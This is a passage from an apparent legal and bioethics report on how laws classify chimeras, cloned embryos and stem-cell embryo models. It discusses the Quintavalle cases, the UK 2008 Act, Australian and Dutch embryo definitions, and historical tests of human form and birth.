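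*A case of chimerism-induced paternity confusion* (Sheets, Baird and colleagues, 2017) describes a man whose wife had conceived a son with his sperm at a fertility clinic. Two paternity tests ruled him out as the father. A consumer ancestry test, which compares many more genetic markers, then suggested that he was the boy's uncle. About 10% of his sperm carried the genome of a twin brother who was never born. When a laboratory tested his semen instead of his cheek cells, it put the probability that he was the father at 99.9993%.

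Sheldon Krimsky and Tania Simoncelli, two writers on forensic genetics, argued that chimerism could undermine the courts' reliance on DNA. The law professor David Kaye replied that everybody is a chimera in some sense, because mother and foetus exchange cells in every pregnancy, and that this does not affect the DNA people leave at crime scenes. Kaye is probably right about crime scenes, but chimerism did cause DNA tests to indicate wrongly that Lydia Fairchild was not her children's mother.

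Nobody in these disputes doubted that the parent was a human being and a legal person. All the cells were human, whichever genome they carried. The tests were accurate for the samples taken, and the mistake was assuming that one sample represented the whole body. A court applying a species test would probably rely on DNA too. In an organism made from two species, a cheek swab and a liver biopsy could give opposite answers, so the court would first have to decide which tissue counts. Keegan's case also suggests that the law counts organisms rather than genomes, since she developed from two embryos but had one birth certificate and one vote.

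Animal tissue in a human body has not raised doubts about legal personhood either. In January 2022 surgeons in Maryland replaced David Bennett's failing heart with one from a pig that had ten genetic alterations, including six added human genes. The organ was still identifiably a pig's, but nobody suggested that he had stopped being a legal person during the two months he lived with it. Under a species test he was also a person, because he had human parents and the heart was keeping a human organism alive. A law that required a person to consist entirely of human cells would have excluded him, along with many people who have heart valves from pigs or cows.

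### Human cells in rats, monkeys and mice

Putting human cells into animals raises harder questions, especially when the cells are neurons. In *Maturation and circuit integration of transplanted human cortical organoids*, Revah, Gore and colleagues (2022) transplanted human brain organoids into the area of rats' cortex that processes touch. The rats had weak immune systems, so they would not reject the tissue, and were three to seven days old, an age when the brain is still forming connections. Two months later, scans showed human tissue in 81% of the animals, and over three months the grafts grew ninefold. The rats' blood vessels grew into the grafts, giving them the blood supply that an organoid in a dish lacks.

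The grafts also worked as part of the rats' brains. When the researchers moved a rat's whiskers, about 54% of the human neurons they were tracking fired more.

The next experiment tested whether human neurons could influence behaviour. Nine rats received human cells that fired in response to blue light, and an optical fibre delivered pulses of blue and red light to the graft. The rats got water if they licked a spout during a blue pulse, but nothing if they licked during a red one. After 15 days, eight of the nine had learned the difference, compared with none of the nine control rats, whose human cells did not respond to light. A signal that began in human neurons could guide what a rat did. This is good evidence that the graft was connected to the rat's brain, but not that it worked like a human cortex. It lacked a cortex's normal layers, and the rats only had to notice that the graft was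 active.

Tan, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Chimeric contribution of human extended pluripotent stem cells to monkey embryos*, mixed the species much earlier in development. They created macaque embryos in dishes and injected each one six days later with 25 fluorescently tagged human stem cells. According to Lab Online's *Researchers create human–monkey chimeric embryos*, 132 embryos contained human cells after one day, and 103 chimeric embryos were still developing after ten. Only three remained by day 19, when the team ended the experiment. The human cells had multiplied and formed several early cell types.

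The same group had tried this with pig embryos in 2017, but few human cells took hold, possibly because the human and pig lineages are separated by about 90 million years of evolution. According to Salk Institute's *Chimeric tool advanced for wide range of regenerative medicine, biomedical research applications* (2021), the researchers hope that what they learn from monkeys will eventually help them grow human organs in pigs. The method is harder to control than a graft because a surgeon decides where an organoid goes, whereas stem cells in an early embryo could in principle become part of any organ, including the brain, ovaries or testes.

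In September 2026 the Stanford group behind the rat study went further with mice. Stanford Report's *Researchers create advanced model for studying brain development, disorders* (2026) describes how they bred mice with almost no cerebral cortex and filled the space with human organoids. The human tissue formed working connections with the mouse's brain and spinal cord, and it contained a type of nerve cell that scientists had previously seen only in human brains at autopsy. The Transmitter's *Human brain organoids flourish in emptied mouse cortex* (2026) reports that the researchers used the mice to study oxygen shortage around birth, which can cause cerebral palsy.

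In the earlier work, the rats' own neurons matured faster than the human ones and competed with them for connections, according to Move the Needle's *Inside the mice growing human brain tissue* (2026). Mice bred without a cortex could still walk and explore, and only closer testing revealed problems with memory and fine coordination. Much of what such a mouse does must therefore depend on the parts of its brain that are still mouse tissue.

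Other teams are adding more kinds of human cells. Jin, Ma and colleagues grew human neurons together with human supporting and immune cells in mouse brains (*Chimeric brain models to study human glial-neuronal and macroglial-microglial interactions*, 2026). The Debrief, a science news site, reports that researchers injected human cells into the amniotic fluid around developing mice. Some of the cells settled in the liver and made human albumin, a blood protein.

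### Applying the species test

El Mostrador's *Un ratón con un cerebro parcialmente humano* (2026) asks whether creatures like the Stanford mice should have the legal status of animals, of human beings or something in between. A species test classes them as animals. Each has two mouse parents, and its own heart and lungs keep the graft alive, so the human tissue is part of a mouse just as the pig heart was part of Bennett. The exclusion lists in Idaho and Utah would then bar the mice from personhood as nonhuman animals. Even a wholly human cortex would not change the result, because a species test gives the brain no more weight than the liver.

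That is the main objection to using the species test here. Few people would worry about a mouse with a human liver, but Huang (2026) reports in *Mice with human brain cells offer a tool to study disease* that ethicists are asking whether human brain tissue changes how scientists should treat the mice. A defender of the test could reply, as with organoids, that welfare rules can deal with any suffering.

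Human-monkey embryos are a real borderline case. If one developed to birth with a third of its cells human, the usual biological tests would not settle its species, because it would have ancestors of both species and its DNA would vary from tissue to tissue. A court could treat the monkey embryo as the organism and the human cells as a graft, which makes sense for 25 cells but is less convincing for a third of the body. None of the state laws has a default rule for an organism whose species is in doubt.

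### The federal chimera bill

The *Human-Animal Chimera Prohibition Act of 2025* (H.R. 2161) would try to keep this question from arising by making it a crime to create such chimeras. Representative Chris Smith of New Jersey and three other Republicans introduced it in the U.S. House in March 2025. The tracker wtfvote.us lists no action since the bill was referred to the Judiciary Committee on the day it was introduced. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 unless it passes first.

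A proposed US law would prohibit ten kinds of chimera. Several are embryos, such as those made from a human egg and animal sperm, or from a human nucleus in an animal egg. British law lets researchers create both under licence. Others are "nonhuman life forms" engineered to grow human eggs or sperm, to have a brain made mostly of human tissue, or to resemble humans physically. Anyone who knowingly created a prohibited chimera could go to prison for up to ten years, and anyone who profited would also face a civil fine of at least $1 million.

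The first item covers a human embryo that has received nonhuman cells "to render the embryo's membership in the species Homo sapiens uncertain". Unlike a species test, it depends on doubt about the embryo's species rather than a determination of it. A U.S. Senate bill from the 2005–06 Congress used almost the same phrase, as do the bans that Louisiana passed in 2009 and Arizona in 2010.

In the ban, "to render" could refer to the scientist's purpose or to the result. A scientist who adds ten mouse cells to a human embryo to see where they go does not intend to create doubt about its species, so if the phrase refers to purpose, the ban might never apply. If it refers to the result, a court would have to decide whose doubt counts. Someone who defines species by descent might say that the mouse cells had added a second line of ancestors, while someone who defines it by similarity would see no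 real change. A prosecutor would also have to prove that the scientist knew the embryo's species was uncertain, even though experts disagree about whether it is.

The brain item uses a predominance test, covering a brain "derived wholly or predominantly from human neural tissues", but does not specify how to measure predominance. In an ordinary mouse, the cortex contains about a fifth of the brain's neurons and makes up about two-fifths of its weight. A graft that exactly replaced the cortex would therefore make up less than half the brain on both measures, though a larger graft could exceed half by weight. A prosecutor could also argue that the cortex should count for more because it handles most of the higher functions. The bill protects research that puts human tissue into animals, but only "if such activities are not prohibited under subsection (a)", so the exemption would not help the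 Stanford team if a court decided that their mice had predominantly human brains.

The item on appearance is too broad. It covers a nonhuman creature engineered to have human facial features or "other bodily morphologies to resemble human features". In the 1990s, researchers in Massachusetts grew cartilage shaped like a human ear under the skin of a mouse's back. The cartilage came from cow cells, so the animal contained no human tissue, but the wording seems to cover it.

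The bill does not address the legal status of a chimera created in violation of it and born alive. The embryo items would presumably stop applying as the chimera grew, since the bill defines a human embryo as an organism of up to eight weeks. The items for creatures past that stage apply only to a "nonhuman life form", so a court would have to decide that the newborn was not human before applying them. If the newborn was still a prohibited chimera, transporting or receiving it "for any purpose" would also be a crime. Read literally, that could include an ambulance crew that knew what it was carrying. If somebody killed the newborn, the bill would not settle whether the charge should be homicide or animal cruelty.

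Criminal laws do not usually deal with such matters, but this bill's sponsors evidently thought that someone might create these organisms. One could also arrive from abroad. A model bill from the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, would make classification even more confusing. The *Human-Animal Chimera Prohibition Act* defines a human embryo as a human organism from fertilisation "until natural death", so every adult would be an embryo.

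Research policies also aim mainly at prevention. The rules in the United States, Japan and China generally require scientists to take steps to avoid producing chimeras that might acquire human-like dignity, but they differ widely in how much they protect the animals' welfare (Ishii 2026, *Beyond human dignity concerns*).

### A patent on a creature nobody had made

Stuart Newman, a cell biologist at New York Medical College, tried to make the U.S. Patent and Trademark Office decide when a chimera counts as human. In December 1997, working with the activist Jeremy Rifkin, he applied for a patent on embryos that combined human cells with those of other animals, such as chimpanzees, and on creatures grown from them. He did not intend to make any. A patent would let him stop others from making them until it expired, and a refusal would discourage companies that wanted to own such creatures.

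The office had announced in 1987 that it would not grant patents on human beings, because the Constitution forbids property rights in them. It rejected Newman's application on the ground that his claims covered a human being, and the rejection became final by early 2005. John Doll, a deputy commissioner for patents, told the *Washington Post* that he did not think anyone knew what percentage separated humans from nonhumans. The office could refuse the patent without knowing that percentage, because it only had to find that some of the creatures Newman described might be human.

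While the application was pending, Congress added a ban on patents for human organisms to a 2004 spending law, and it made the ban permanent in 2011. Dave Weldon gave an assurance that animals with human genes would remain patentable, which settles the question for transgenic animals but does not clearly cover chimeras. A mouse with a human cortex is probably still patentable as a mouse. An embryo that was half human and half chimpanzee would probably not be patentable, but refusing the patent would not make it a person.

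### Five ways to draw the line

A legislature could classify a mixed organism by its cells, brain, appearance, descent or mental capacities. For ordinary people and animals, the first four criteria nearly always give the same classification, and for most adults mental capacities do too.

The share of a chimera's cells that are human depends on what one counts. An adult's body contains roughly 38 trillion bacteria and 30 trillion human cells, so a count that included bacteria would make most people less than half human. A drafter could exclude bacteria and go by weight. But if scientists who grow human organs in pigs produced a pig with a human heart, liver, kidneys, skin and muscles, it could be 60% human by weight and still have a pig's brain and lead a pig's life. If its fat cells came from the pig, gaining fat would also lower its human share and could cost it its legal personhood.

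A test based on brain tissue avoids that result, and it explains why people find the Stanford mice more troubling than a mouse with a human liver. Around 2000 the Stanford biologist Irving Weissman considered making a mouse whose neurons were all human, and Greely led a group that studied the ethics. A mouse's skull has room for only about 70 million neurons, less than a thousandth of the number in a human brain, so the mouse could hardly have anything like human thought. A test based on brain tissue would still make it a person. The Transmitter's *Is it time to worry about brain chimeras?* points out that scientists have already mixed rat and mouse neurons in one brain, which raises the prospect of a larger animal with a mostly human brain. In that animal, the brain's size and organisation would matter more than the origin of its cells.

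Judges once used appearance to decide who counted as human. William Blackstone wrote in his eighteenth-century account of English law that a "monster" without human shape could not inherit land, but a deformed child with human shape could. This rule would have excluded some babies with severe malformations, even though nobody doubted their parentage or species. It would also exclude an animal that looked like an ordinary monkey but had a largely human brain.

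Descent gives a clear answer for people like Bennett. For chimeras that began as embryos, a legislature could add that the organism belongs to the species of the host embryo that received the foreign cells. This rule works for a macaque embryo injected with 25 human cells, but not for embryos made with a technique that mouse researchers have used since the 1990s. They inject stem cells into a host embryo with doubled chromosomes, whose own cells can form the placenta but rarely contribute to the body, so the pup grows almost entirely from the injected cells. If somebody did this with human stem cells and a monkey host, the baby could be human in practically every cell, but the rule would class it as a monkey.

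Many critics of the research worry mainly about mental capacities, and Lab Manager reports that possible cognitive enhancement of the host animal is a major source of controversy. Loike's *When Does a Smart Mouse Become Human?* describes mice that received immature glial cells, the brain's supporting cells, from human foetuses. They did almost four times as well as normal mice on a variety of cognition tests. The comparison was only with other mice, so it does not suggest that they thought like people. If personhood required passing a test of mental ability, newborn babies would not qualify. Such a test is more useful for deciding whether to recognise as a person a creature that the other criteria exclude. If a chimera born to a monkey could one day explain why it did not want to be a laboratory animal, it would be hard to justify denying it personhood because of its mother's species.

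## How did legislatures redefine the embryo after cloning?

No court has yet had to decide whether a chimera is a human being, but British courts have had to decide whether a cloned embryo was a human embryo. The question arose because Parliament had defined embryos by fertilisation, which cloning does not involve. Embryo laws regulate what laboratories and clinics may do. They do not make an embryo a legal person, a question that arises mainly in abortion law. But like anyone who writes a species test, their drafters had to describe a kind of living thing in words that would still fit when somebody found a new way to make it.

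### Fertilisation in the 1990 Act

Louise Brown, the first baby conceived by in vitro fertilisation (IVF), was born in 1978. Four years later the British government set up a committee under the philosopher Mary Warnock to advise on fertility treatment and embryo research. Its 1984 report led to the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990. Researchers now needed a licence from a new regulator, the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA), to create or use human embryos. Keeping an embryo in the laboratory for more than 14 days became a crime.

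The UK's Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990 defined an embryo as "a live human embryo where fertilisation is complete", and included eggs in the process of fertilisation. This covered every human embryo that had been made by then.

Dolly the sheep was born in 1996. Her makers removed the nucleus from an unfertilised egg, replaced it with the nucleus of an adult sheep's body cell and made the egg start dividing. British lawyers call this cell nuclear replacement. With human cells, it would produce an embryo with nearly the same DNA as the body cell's donor, without any sperm.

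Bruno Quintavalle, who led the anti-abortion ProLife Alliance, asked the High Court to declare that the Act did not cover cloned embryos. His group opposed cloning, and a ruling that it was unregulated would force Parliament to legislate.

### Quintavalle in three courts

Mr Justice Crane agreed with Quintavalle on 15 November 2001. He held that an embryo created without fertilisation could not be one "where fertilisation is complete", according to the case summary *Regina (on the Application of Bruno Quintavalle on Behalf of Pro-Life Alliance)*.

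Under that ruling, British law did not stop anyone from trying to clone a baby. According to Independent Catholic News, the health secretary, Alan Milburn, immediately introduced an emergency bill, which Parliament rushed through in December. The new law banned placing in a woman any embryo created other than by fertilisation. Research on cloned embryos remained unregulated.

The government appealed, and in January 2002 the Court of Appeal reversed the decision. The judges admitted that their reading was "strained" but thought it justified because the Act's wording could just about allow it and the reading was plainly necessary to save the Act's purpose, according to the summary *Regina (Quintavalle) v Secretary of State for Health*.

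In March 2003 the House of Lords, then the highest court, reached the same result and did not accept that its reading was strained. The five judges held that "where fertilisation is complete" set when the Act began to protect an embryo, not how the embryo had to be made. In *Regina v Secretary of State for Health ex parte Quintavalle*, Lord Bingham said that a court should give effect to Parliament's purpose, reading each provision in the context of the whole statute and its history. He gave the example of a judge in the 1970s who had to decide whether a tape recording was a "document". The judge decided that it was, because the main function of a document was to provide information and a recording did that too.

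Emily Jackson, a law lecturer who was then a member of the HFEA, explained the reasoning in BioNews. The definition of "embryo" contained the word "embryo", so the drafters must have taken its ordinary meaning for granted. The important words were "live" and "human", which excluded dead embryos and animal ones. The drafters were not trying to distinguish between methods of creation, because nobody in 1990 had thought there was more than one.

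Quintavalle disputed that last claim in *Shoddy judgement from law lords*, published in BioNews. He pointed out that the Warnock report had discussed nuclear replacement and that the Act made one form of it a crime. He argued that Parliament therefore knew about cloning and chose the word "fertilisation" deliberately.

Quintavalle was right that cloning was already known. In 1986 Steen Willadsen had reported producing lambs by moving nuclei from early sheep embryos into unfertilised eggs. But the Act's ban covered only replacing the nucleus of a cell of an embryo, and an unfertilised egg is not an embryo, so the ban did not apply to the method that produced Dolly. Quintavalle's account also implies that Parliament knowingly left cloned human embryos unprotected in a statute whose purpose was to protect embryos. The Lords' conclusion is more plausible, even if Lord Bingham overstated Parliament's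 ignorance.

### How far purposive reading can go

When judges read a statute in light of its purpose, they may not ask what Parliament would have done if it had foreseen the new technique, because that would be legislating. They may apply the existing words to something new only if it is the same sort of thing that Parliament was dealing with.

The cloned embryo was an easy case in this respect. Lord Millett observed that cloned embryos differed from other embryos only in how they were created. The statute's purpose was also clear. Lord Steyn said that Parliament had meant its protection of embryos to be "comprehensive". The same method of interpretation would have helped much less if people had disagreed about whether the new thing was an embryo, or if the statute had served two conflicting purposes.

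The next case came within four years, in November 2006, when researchers at King's College London and Newcastle University applied for licences to put human nuclei into animal eggs because human eggs were scarce. Nearly all the DNA directing the embryo's development would be human, but the egg would also contribute animal mitochondria, which supply a cell with energy and carry a little DNA of their own. The Select Committee on Science and Technology's *The HFEA and the current regulatory framework* describes how the regulator tried to decide whether such embryos were "live human embryos".

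The HFEA used two tests. The first was whether the embryo had a complete human genome. The HFEA's scientific advisers agreed that such an embryo should count as human, which favoured including the new embryos. The second was whether the embryo could ever be viable, on which the experts had no agreed answer. This test came from Lord Millett's description of a human embryo as a live human organism with "a full set of 46 chromosomes" and the normal potential to become a foetus and eventually a human being.

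That sentence works badly as a definition. Embryos with Down's syndrome usually have 47 chromosomes, yet nobody thinks they fall outside the Act. The committee objected to the viability test because it was circular. The only conclusive way to find out whether an embryo is viable is to put it in a woman, which was illegal for these embryos. Research on any embryo that failed the test would also be unregulated.

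In January 2007 the HFEA decided that the hybrid embryos were probably within its remit, then postponed the applications for a public consultation. It granted the licences a year later, while Parliament was debating a new Act.

### The repair of 2008

The *Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 2008* amended the 1990 Act to remove the fertilisation requirement from the definition of "embryo", which now means "a live human embryo". The definition also covers an egg undergoing fertilisation or any other process capable of producing an embryo.

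Fertilisation is still legally relevant to pregnancy, because only a "permitted embryo" may be placed in a woman. According to the Act's official explanatory notes, such an embryo must come from an egg from a woman's ovaries and sperm from a man's testes, and nobody may have altered its DNA or added cells to it. Scientists can therefore apply to study cloned embryos but cannot use them to start a pregnancy, so the emergency law of 2001 was no longer needed. The new drafting is better than the original because how an embryo was created is relevant to whether a pregnancy is safe or acceptable, but not to whether a laboratory needs a licence.

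Parliament put mixtures of human and animal material in a separate class, the "human admixed embryo". It covers:

- an embryo made by putting a human nucleus or cell into an animal egg or cell whose own nucleus has been removed, as the London and Newcastle teams proposed;
- an embryo made from human eggs and animal sperm, or the reverse, or by combining a human and an animal pronucleus (the nucleus that an egg or sperm contributes at fertilisation);
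- a human embryo with any sequence of animal DNA added to one or more of its cells;
- a human embryo with one or more animal cells added;
- any other embryo that contains both human and animal DNA, but in which the animal DNA "is not predominant".

Researchers need a licence to make or keep one. They must destroy it after 14 days, or earlier if the primitive streak (the line of cells that marks the start of the body's layout) appears. Nobody may place it in a woman or an animal.

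Predominance matters only for the last item. For the others, a laboratory can tell from what it did whether the law applies. Adding a single mouse cell to a human embryo makes it an admixed embryo. A macaque embryo injected with 25 human cells, like those described earlier, starts as an animal embryo, so only the last item could cover it. Its animal DNA clearly predominates, so it falls outside the class. If the human cells multiplied until they supplied half the DNA, it would come within the class, even though nobody had done anything to it since the injection.

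The Act does not specify how to measure predominance, and the answer can depend on the method. An animal egg may contain 400,000 copies of mitochondrial DNA, each about 16,500 base pairs long. Together they roughly match the 6.4 billion base pairs in a human nucleus, so an embryo made by putting a human nucleus in an animal egg would begin with about as much animal DNA as human. The human share then grows, because the nuclear DNA doubles with every cell division while the mitochondrial DNA hardly increases in the first few days. Measured by function, the embryo is overwhelmingly human throughout. The drafters avoided this problem for the London and Newcastle embryos by listing them by name.

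### Updating the definition without a new Act

The 2008 Act also lets the health secretary expand the definitions of "embryo", "eggs" or "sperm" as science advances, through regulations that both Houses must approve. A similar power lets ministers amend the list of admixed embryos, but not delete items from it.

Parliament limited the first power so that regulations under it cannot classify anything containing non-human DNA as an "embryo". If something is partly animal, ministers have to use the powers over admixed embryos instead, which keeps the ban on implantation in place.

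A related power was used in 2015, when Parliament approved regulations that extended the meaning of permitted eggs and embryos so that women with mitochondrial disease could have children using a donor's healthy mitochondria. But by 2024 no one had used the power to extend the meaning of "embryo", according to *Regulating embryo models in the UK* (Jackson, 2024).

### Australia and the Netherlands

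Australia's definition is more detailed than the British one. An entity is a human embryo from the first cell division after fertilisation, or if it arises from "any other process that initiates organised development" and has a human nuclear genome, altered or not. An entity of the second kind must also be able to develop at least until the primitive streak forms, about two weeks after fertilisation. The definition stops applying at eight weeks.

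The Dutch Embryo Act of 2002 sets a simpler and more demanding test. It defines an embryo as a cell or connected system of cells with "the capacity to develop into a human being". The method of creation is irrelevant, so a cloned embryo qualifies if it has that capacity.

The Dutch wording, read literally, excludes many ordinary IVF embryos because they have defects that would stop them from ever developing into a baby. Jackson points out that British law gives such embryos the same protection as healthy ones. In the Netherlands, a researcher could in theory argue that an embryo with these defects is not legally an embryo. The test could also include too much. In mice, reprogrammed skin cells have grown into whole animals with the help of a host embryo, so a skin cell has the capacity to develop into a human being if the test allows enough outside help. A workable test has to specify how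 much help counts.

Other countries listed the techniques they knew about. Swedish law refers to fertilised eggs and eggs subjected to nuclear transfer, so it covers cloning. The list, updated after Dolly, did not cover the next method, which uses no egg.

### Embryos made from stem cells

Stem cell-based embryo models are clusters of cells that organise themselves into something like an early embryo. Scientists make them from embryonic stem cells or reprogrammed adult cells, without eggs or sperm. Some imitate only one process, such as the formation of the segments that become the spine, while others imitate the whole embryo. A "blastoid" resembles an embryo of about five to seven days and contains the three cell types found at that stage, including those that would form the placenta. In September 2023 a team reported a model with most of the known features of a 14-day embryo.

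Laboratories can make these models in large numbers, and researchers can use them to study why so many pregnancies fail in the first weeks. No one knows how far the models could develop. Luijkx, Ashtar and colleagues report in *Beyond integration* (2026) that no human or animal model has developed continuously for long in the laboratory, and that none transferred to an animal's womb has produced offspring.

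Australia's regulator was the first that had to decide whether embryo-like structures made from reprogrammed body cells were legally embryos. According to the review *Three-Dimensional Models of Implantation Using Human Stem Cells*, Australian researchers told the embryo research committee in 2020 that they had made such structures, called "iBlastoids". In June the committee stopped further experiments while it considered the law. It decided that iBlastoids were human embryos under the statute. In October 2022 it issued the first licence, which allowed up to 117,010 of them. The donors of the original cells had to give specific consent, and the researchers had to stop before day 14 or when a primitive streak began to form.

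Under the committee's reading of the law, a model counts as an embryo only if it is "an intact conceptus" that could develop all the parts of a normal embryo, including the placenta and other supporting tissues. The model does not have to form a primitive streak or follow the normal sequence of development. The law therefore covers a sufficiently complete blastoid but not a model of the spine.

The Nuffield Council on Bioethics claimed in 2026 that this interpretation had "effectively halted" such research in Australia, which overstates its legal effect because the committee has licensed the work. But the first licence took more than two years, which delayed experiments that the legislature had never considered.

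Experts disagree about whether the Dutch definition covers embryo models. Holm (2025), in *Human Stem Cell-Based Embryo Models in Implantation Research*, thinks it plausibly covers some of them. Luijkx and colleagues conclude that it doesn't cover present models, because nobody has shown that even an animal embryo model can develop to birth. The definition would start to cover a model once scientists had good evidence that it could develop fully, so both views could be right at different times.

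British law defines an embryo as "a live human embryo", so it covers embryo models only if they are embryos in the ordinary sense of the word. The HFEA considers that they are not. Jackson agrees, because dictionaries describe an embryo as unborn offspring or the product of a fertilised egg, and most scientists do not call the models embryos. She argues that nobody in 2003 doubted that a cloned embryo was an embryo, whereas treating a model as one would strain the rules of interpretation.

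The dictionary argument is weak, since a cloned embryo does not come from a fertilised egg either. The argument from scientific usage is stronger, but usage can change. Fleischer (2024), in *‘No nameless horrors’*, draws two standards from the Lords' decision: whether the thing is physically indistinguishable from an embryo, and whether it could develop into a human being. Current embryo models meet neither. If a future model met both, a judge who followed *Quintavalle* would struggle to exclude it on the basis of how scientists had made it. A laboratory that had worked on it without a licence could then turn out to have committed a crime.

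| Law | What makes something an embryo | Cloned embryo | Complete embryo model |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK, 1990 | Fertilisation, read literally | Outside in the High Court, inside on appeal | Never tested |
| UK, since 2008 | The ordinary meaning of "embryo", if live and human | Inside | Unclear; the regulator treats it as outside |
| Australia | Organised development with the potential to reach the primitive-streak stage | Inside if it has that potential | Inside if judged intact |
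| Netherlands | Capacity to develop into a human being | Inside if it has that capacity | Probably outside for now |

### Can anyone measure developmental potential?

The Australian and Dutch tests, and one of Fleischer's standards, depend on what an entity could become. Finding this out directly for an embryo model would mean placing it in a woman's womb, which would endanger her and any child. The House of Commons committee identified the same difficulty with hybrid embryos in 2007.

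Scientists can look for indirect evidence, such as which cell types an embryo model contains, how it is organised, which genes are active and how fast it grows. Luijkx and colleagues found no consensus on which of these features predict further development or how much weight each deserves. Ordinary embryos are also a poor standard for comparison. Clinics choose the embryos that look best, yet only 54.5% of single-embryo transfers in patients under 35 led to a live birth in the figures they cite. In the United Kingdom, HFEA's *House of Lords debate* (2026) puts the average at 31% for fresh embryos of all patients in 2023. A rule that required an embryo to be more likely than not to produce a baby would exclude most embryos in British fertility clinics.

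Part of the dispute is about the meaning of "potential". Luijkx and colleagues distinguish three accounts, in which potential means that development to birth is possible in some circumstances, that it is likely, or that the entity has an inner disposition to develop, whether or not anything prevents it. On the first account, a healthy embryo left in a dish until it is too late to implant has lost its potential, because no available technique could bring it to birth. On the third, it had potential all along, as an acorn does if nobody plants it. A statute that refers only to "potential" or "capacity" leaves a regulator to choose among these accounts.

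A paper in *Cell* proposes a "Turing test" for embryo models. A human model would have to pass reliably through the main stages of early development, and an equally complex animal model would have to grow into a foetus in an animal's womb. There is precedent for relying on animal evidence. When Lord Millett attributed potential to cloned human embryos, nobody had cloned a human being, and the best evidence came from a cloned sheep. But species differ in how early embryos are shaped and when they implant, so a positive result in mice or monkeys would still leave doubt about human models.

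Holm adds that it is unclear what the test would certify, because laboratories constantly alter their recipes. If a team changes the growth medium or the starting cells, it may still have the same model, to which the old evidence applies, or it may have a new one whose potential nobody has studied. IVF embryos do not raise this difficulty, because billions of births show what a fertilised human egg can become.

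### Reform by potential or by origin

Dutch and Swedish expert advisers recommend bringing the most complete embryo models under their countries' embryo laws, either by revising the statutory definition or by adding provisions for such models. One Dutch report calls them "non-conventional embryos" and observes that they look and behave like other embryos, at least up to 14 days. The voluntary code of practice that British researchers published in 2024 would also classify a model as an embryo, and treat it as one, if it very likely had the potential to develop fully in a human womb.

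In 2024 the Nuffield Council on Bioethics recommended that the law treat embryo models and embryos as distinct, even if scientists become unable to tell them apart, because they differ in origin and purpose. A French advisory body reached a similar conclusion. Holm objects that it would be inconsistent for the law to treat two identical things differently.

His objection is sound if the purpose of embryo law is to protect entities for what they are. But the Nuffield Council's rule would be much easier to apply, since a laboratory's records show whether it started with an egg or with stem cells, and nobody would have to measure potential. The rule would also avoid repeating the mistake of 1990, provided that models had their own rules. The gap in 2001 opened because embryos outside the definition had none. Mixtures, such as a model assembled partly from the cells of an IVF embryo, would be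 harder to classify.

Ministers could bring embryo models within the existing Act by regulations, but Jackson warns that this would be a blunt instrument. Every laboratory in the field would need an HFEA licence before continuing, and the Act does not let the regulator apply lighter rules to some embryos than to others. The regulations also could not cover models that combine human cells with cells from other primates, which international guidelines have envisaged, because ministers cannot add anything with non-human DNA to the ordinary definition of an embryo.

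Fleischer proposes a new class of "embryo model", defined as a live human embryo model created by a process other than fertilisation and "not intrinsically capable of developing into a human". This definition keeps failed IVF embryos in the protected category, but it would need an exception for cloned embryos, because many of them could not develop fully and might fall into the less protected class. It also brings back the need to judge whether an entity has the potential to develop into a human.

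The government has moved slowly. HFEA's *Modernising fertility law* (2023) recommended changes to the Act, and the regulator suggested that some statutory control of embryo models might be proportionate in future. Asked in July 2025 about regulating the models, the health minister Baroness Merron said the government had made "no formal assessment", according to the Department of Health and Social Care's *Human Embryo Experiments* (2025). On 4 June 2026 Baroness Deech, a former chair of the HFEA, asked the House of Lords for a select committee and a draft bill. Hansard's *Thursday 4th June 2026* (2026) records her view that the models "may verge on becoming real human embryos" and need their own method of regulation. The HFEA's briefing for that debate focused on patient safety, online clinics and the power to impose fines.

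The Nuffield Council on Bioethics asked in the same month for three amendments: a statement that models and embryos are legally distinct, a ban on implanting models in people or animals for reproduction, and a supervised trial of lighter regulation. The ban is the most urgent because Jackson and Fleischer both conclude that implanting a model in a woman is not a crime in Britain, where the existing offence applies only to embryos. The HFEA's chief executive has said that the law does not allow clinics to use models in treating patients, but that may not deter someone working outside a clinic. *Regulating stem cell–based embryo model research in Japan* (Sawai, Ishida and colleagues, 2025) describes proposed Japanese guidelines that treat models as distinct from embryos and explicitly prohibit transferring one into a uterus. Such a ban would work whether or not a court later decided that the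 models were embryos.

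## What do the laws of birth, death and animal protection teach?

Statutes on embryos are only a few decades old, but lawyers have been deciding who counts as human, born or dead since ancient times. New knowledge or technology has at some point upset the rules for each of these, and more recently the rules on which animals the law protects.

### Human form

The Roman jurist Paulus, writing around the year 200, held that a woman had not borne a child if the newborn's form was "contrary to the likeness of the human race". A baby with extra limbs still counted, because Paulus thought its body was more or less complete. The question mattered to parents because Roman law gave them privileges according to how many children they had. Ulpian, a jurist of the same period, thought even a monstrous birth should count towards the total because the parents were not to blame for it. His answer did not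 decide the status of the newborn.

Under Blackstone's rule, a "monster" could not inherit land. This meant a birth without human shape that in some part bore "the resemblance of the brute creation". A widower could normally keep his wife's land for life if the couple had had a living child, but a monster did not count as a child.

People treated a baby's appearance partly as evidence of its descent. For centuries many believed that a woman could conceive by an animal, so an animal-like feature seemed to show that the baby's father was not human. In the 1820s and 1830s the French anatomists Étienne Geoffroy Saint-Hilaire and his son Isidore explained malformations as ordinary development that had stopped early or gone wrong. If they were right, a baby with a misshapen face was as human in origin as its siblings.

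The test also had no clear threshold. Paulus made an exception for extra limbs and Blackstone made one for deformity, but neither explained how much deformity was too much. A child misjudged under the test could lose its inheritance and, in Rome, its life.

English judges stopped relying on the rule, although no statute required it. In 2000 the Court of Appeal had to decide whether surgeons could separate conjoined twins when the operation would kill the weaker one, who had no working heart or lungs of her own. The judges treated her as a person, so they had to find a legal justification for her death before allowing the operation.

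Until 2011, Spain's civil code recognised a newborn as a person only if it had a "human figure" and lived for 24 hours outside the womb. Removing these conditions took legislation, which kept the requirements of live birth and complete separation from the mother. The legislature did not need to replace human form with another biological test, because any baby that a woman conceives and bears has human ancestors.

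### Birth

At common law, killing a foetus was not homicide unless the child was born alive and then died of its injuries. Modern statutes define live birth. In *In re T.A.C.P.* (1992), the Supreme Court of Florida quoted the state's law on birth records, which requires "complete expulsion or extraction" from the mother, followed by a sign of life such as a breath or a heartbeat. The federal born-alive definition uses nearly the same words.

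The word "complete" already matters in foetal surgery. In 2016 surgeons in Houston lifted most of a foetus out of the womb at 23 weeks to remove a tumour, then put her back. Her mother gave birth 12 weeks later. A definition like Florida's would not have counted her as born during the operation, although her heart was beating, because she had not left the womb completely.

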